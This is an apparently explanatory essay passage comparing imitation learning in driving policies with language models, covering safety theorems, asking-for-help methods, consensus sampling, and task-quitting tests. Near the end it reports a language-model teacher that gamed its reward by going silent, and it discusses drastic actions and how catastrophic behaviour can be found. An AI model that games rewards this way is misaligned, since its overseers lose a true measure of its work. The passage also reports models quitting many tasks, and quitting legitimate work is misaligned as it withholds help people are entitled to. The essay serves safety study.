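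The theorems rest on assumptions that are hard to meet on a road. The list of candidates has to include the demonstrator's exact policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. Designers have to choose α without knowing w. The world has to react the same way whoever chose the action, which would not be true if pedestrians stepped out more readily in front of robotaxis. The demonstrator also has to be available at every step. Even if all these assumptions held, a wrong answer from the human, such as the remote assistant's in the Austin school-bus incident, would not count as a failure of the imitator, because the theorems only compare the imitator with the human.

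A practical version might replace the huge list of candidates with a few trained networks, but these could all have learned the same bad habit. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why the list needs to be broad. Suppose one model of a driver always drives as she does, and a second does too until a road is completely blocked, when it accelerates. If no road in the recordings was blocked, both models have predicted every recorded action equally well, and more recordings of the same kind can't show which is right. The imitator can prefer the first model only because it is simpler. If describing the second takes 20 more bits, and each extra bit halves a model's starting weight, the second keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight however long the recordings are. The paper compares this with the experience of self-driving developers,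 for whom "unprecedented road conditions occur all the time" despite enormous datasets.

Asking for help has a more general limit. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks accumulate. A system that is safe with probability 99.99% at each of 10,000 steps has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them safely. They prove that, in the worst case, any system either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

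They also give conditions under which a system can ask its mentor for help less and less often and still be nearly as safe as the mentor. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that is learnable in a standard technical sense, and an action that the mentor took in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one. The second condition is hard to meet on blocked roads. A road with a gap just wide enough for the car looks much like one with no gap, but driving ahead, the right action on the first road, causes a crash on the second. The condition can hold only if the two roads are very different by the system's measure of similarity.

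### What changes when the imitator works with text

A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second, so its policy has to respond almost at once. *Learning with catastrophes* assumes, as part of its problem definition, that nobody has time to review an action before the system takes it. But a language model that drafts a contract or reviews a medical record can often wait minutes for a person to answer, so for many text-based tasks a human could realistically supply the help that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator needs.

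Doing nothing is also safer for most text-based systems than for cars. A car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash, whereas an unsent email usually does little harm. But a safe option helps only if the system uses it. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 144 tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions, involving simulated tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and health records. In one, the user asks the model to let "Alice Smith" in for a delivery, and it is unclear which person that is.

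In tests by Bonagiri and colleagues, language models quit 10% of tasks on average when the prompt mentioned that they could, and 25% when it told them that they must quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, the first prompt raised average safety by 0.17 and the second by 0.40, while the second lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks under the second prompt and its safety score more than doubled, but Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Another language model simulated the tools and graded the results, and newer models may behave differently. Still, Bonagiri and colleagues describe a "compulsion to act" that resembles driving policies' tendency to keep following the lane.

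Extra time also allows checks that would be too slow for a car. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that releases an answer only if several models could plausibly have written it:

1. Choose one of k models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Calculate how probable that answer is according to each model.
3. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
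4. If the answer is rejected, try again. After R attempts, give no answer.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If they give an answer probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, the method accepts it about 95% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.010, 0.012 and 0.200, it accepts the answer only about 15% of the time, because one model's probability is far higher than the others'. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and the method works without knowing which models those are. With s = 1, it relies on the lowest probability, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator does.

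Both methods can fail when every model shares a mistake. Kalai and colleagues also warn that their method may often give no answer, because even harmless language models may overlap very little in what they write.

Language models have much broader training than most driving policies. Their training data probably includes accounts of roadblocks, floods and evacuations, which should help them in emergencies they have never encountered. In driving, however, vision-language-action models often wrote that the car should stop and then planned to brake too weakly. This gap between text and action may be smaller when the text is itself the output, such as advice to a doctor. It could reappear when a language model operates tools, because it can correctly describe the risk of a money transfer and still make the transfer.

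The consequences of a small error also depend on the task. A steering error can grow as the car drives on. A writer can often correct a bad sentence before anyone acts on it, but one wrong digit in a payment can be as hard to undo as a collision.

Both kinds of imitator learn from records in which disasters are scarce. But people write about disasters far more often than they experience them, so text covers rare events better than driving logs do. However, much of this writing is by people who already knew how the event ended. It contains less about what someone should do with the information available at the time, and nothing about events that have never happened.

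Few current language models are pure imitators, since developers train them further with reinforcement learning. In Arbital's *How common is imitation?*, Christiano expects that imitation methods may stop working as systems become more capable, leading developers to replace or supplement them. Driving fits this prediction quite well, because many of the better remedies for its long-tail failures add a reward or penalty.

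### Failing to act and taking drastic action

An imitator can fail in a rare situation by not doing something necessary, or by doing something drastic that no human would do. Tests of driving policies include many failures to act, such as not stopping for a blocked road.

The harm caused by failing to act depends on what the system is already doing. A car keeps moving when it fails to react, while a chatbot that fails to respond usually does nothing. A language model in the middle of a long task with access to a bank account is more like the car, because it carries on with the task by default. Developers of such systems can learn from driving to make the default safe and not to rely on the system to notice when it should depart from its routine.

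Drastic actions are much rarer in the driving evidence. SimLingo tried to change lanes at a wall and crashed, and PlanT 2.0 often kept accelerating after a collision. These were ordinary manoeuvres at the wrong moment, which is weak support for Cohen and Hutter's view that imitators stay close to human behaviour. It is weak because a driving policy can only steer, brake and accelerate. It could not carry out an elaborate scheme, so the absence of one is little evidence about whether a system that can write software or send money would do so.

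The two failures also call for different tests. Researchers can test for a failure to act by staging a known emergency, as they did with the blocked roads, but they cannot list every drastic action in advance. *Learning with catastrophes* suggests training an adversary to search for situations in which the system does something catastrophic, much as ADV-0 later did with dangerous traffic, but Christiano doubts that this alone is enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate the probability of such behaviour without finding a situation that triggers it.

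Fixing one failure can make the other more likely. In driving, a collision penalty helps policies brake or steer when imitation alone would have them carry on. But reinforcement learning can also strengthen behaviour that the imitator had merely failed to rule out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues demonstrated this with a language model acting as a teacher, rewarded according to how positive a simulated student's replies were. They limited how far its behaviour could depart from the original imitation-trained model's.

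The teacher learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student earned half the maximum reward. Once the silence had begun, the original model assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing it used up little of the teacher's allowance for departing from that model. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original teacher's better in 89% of cases, and in 85% when the allowance was halved.

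Silence is a mild behavior, but a system with more options might find that something drastic earns a high reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues therefore propose keeping the trained system close to the imitator that asks for help, rather than to an ordinary imitator. In theory, this would rule out anything the human would never do. They do not yet know how to build a practical version of that imitator.
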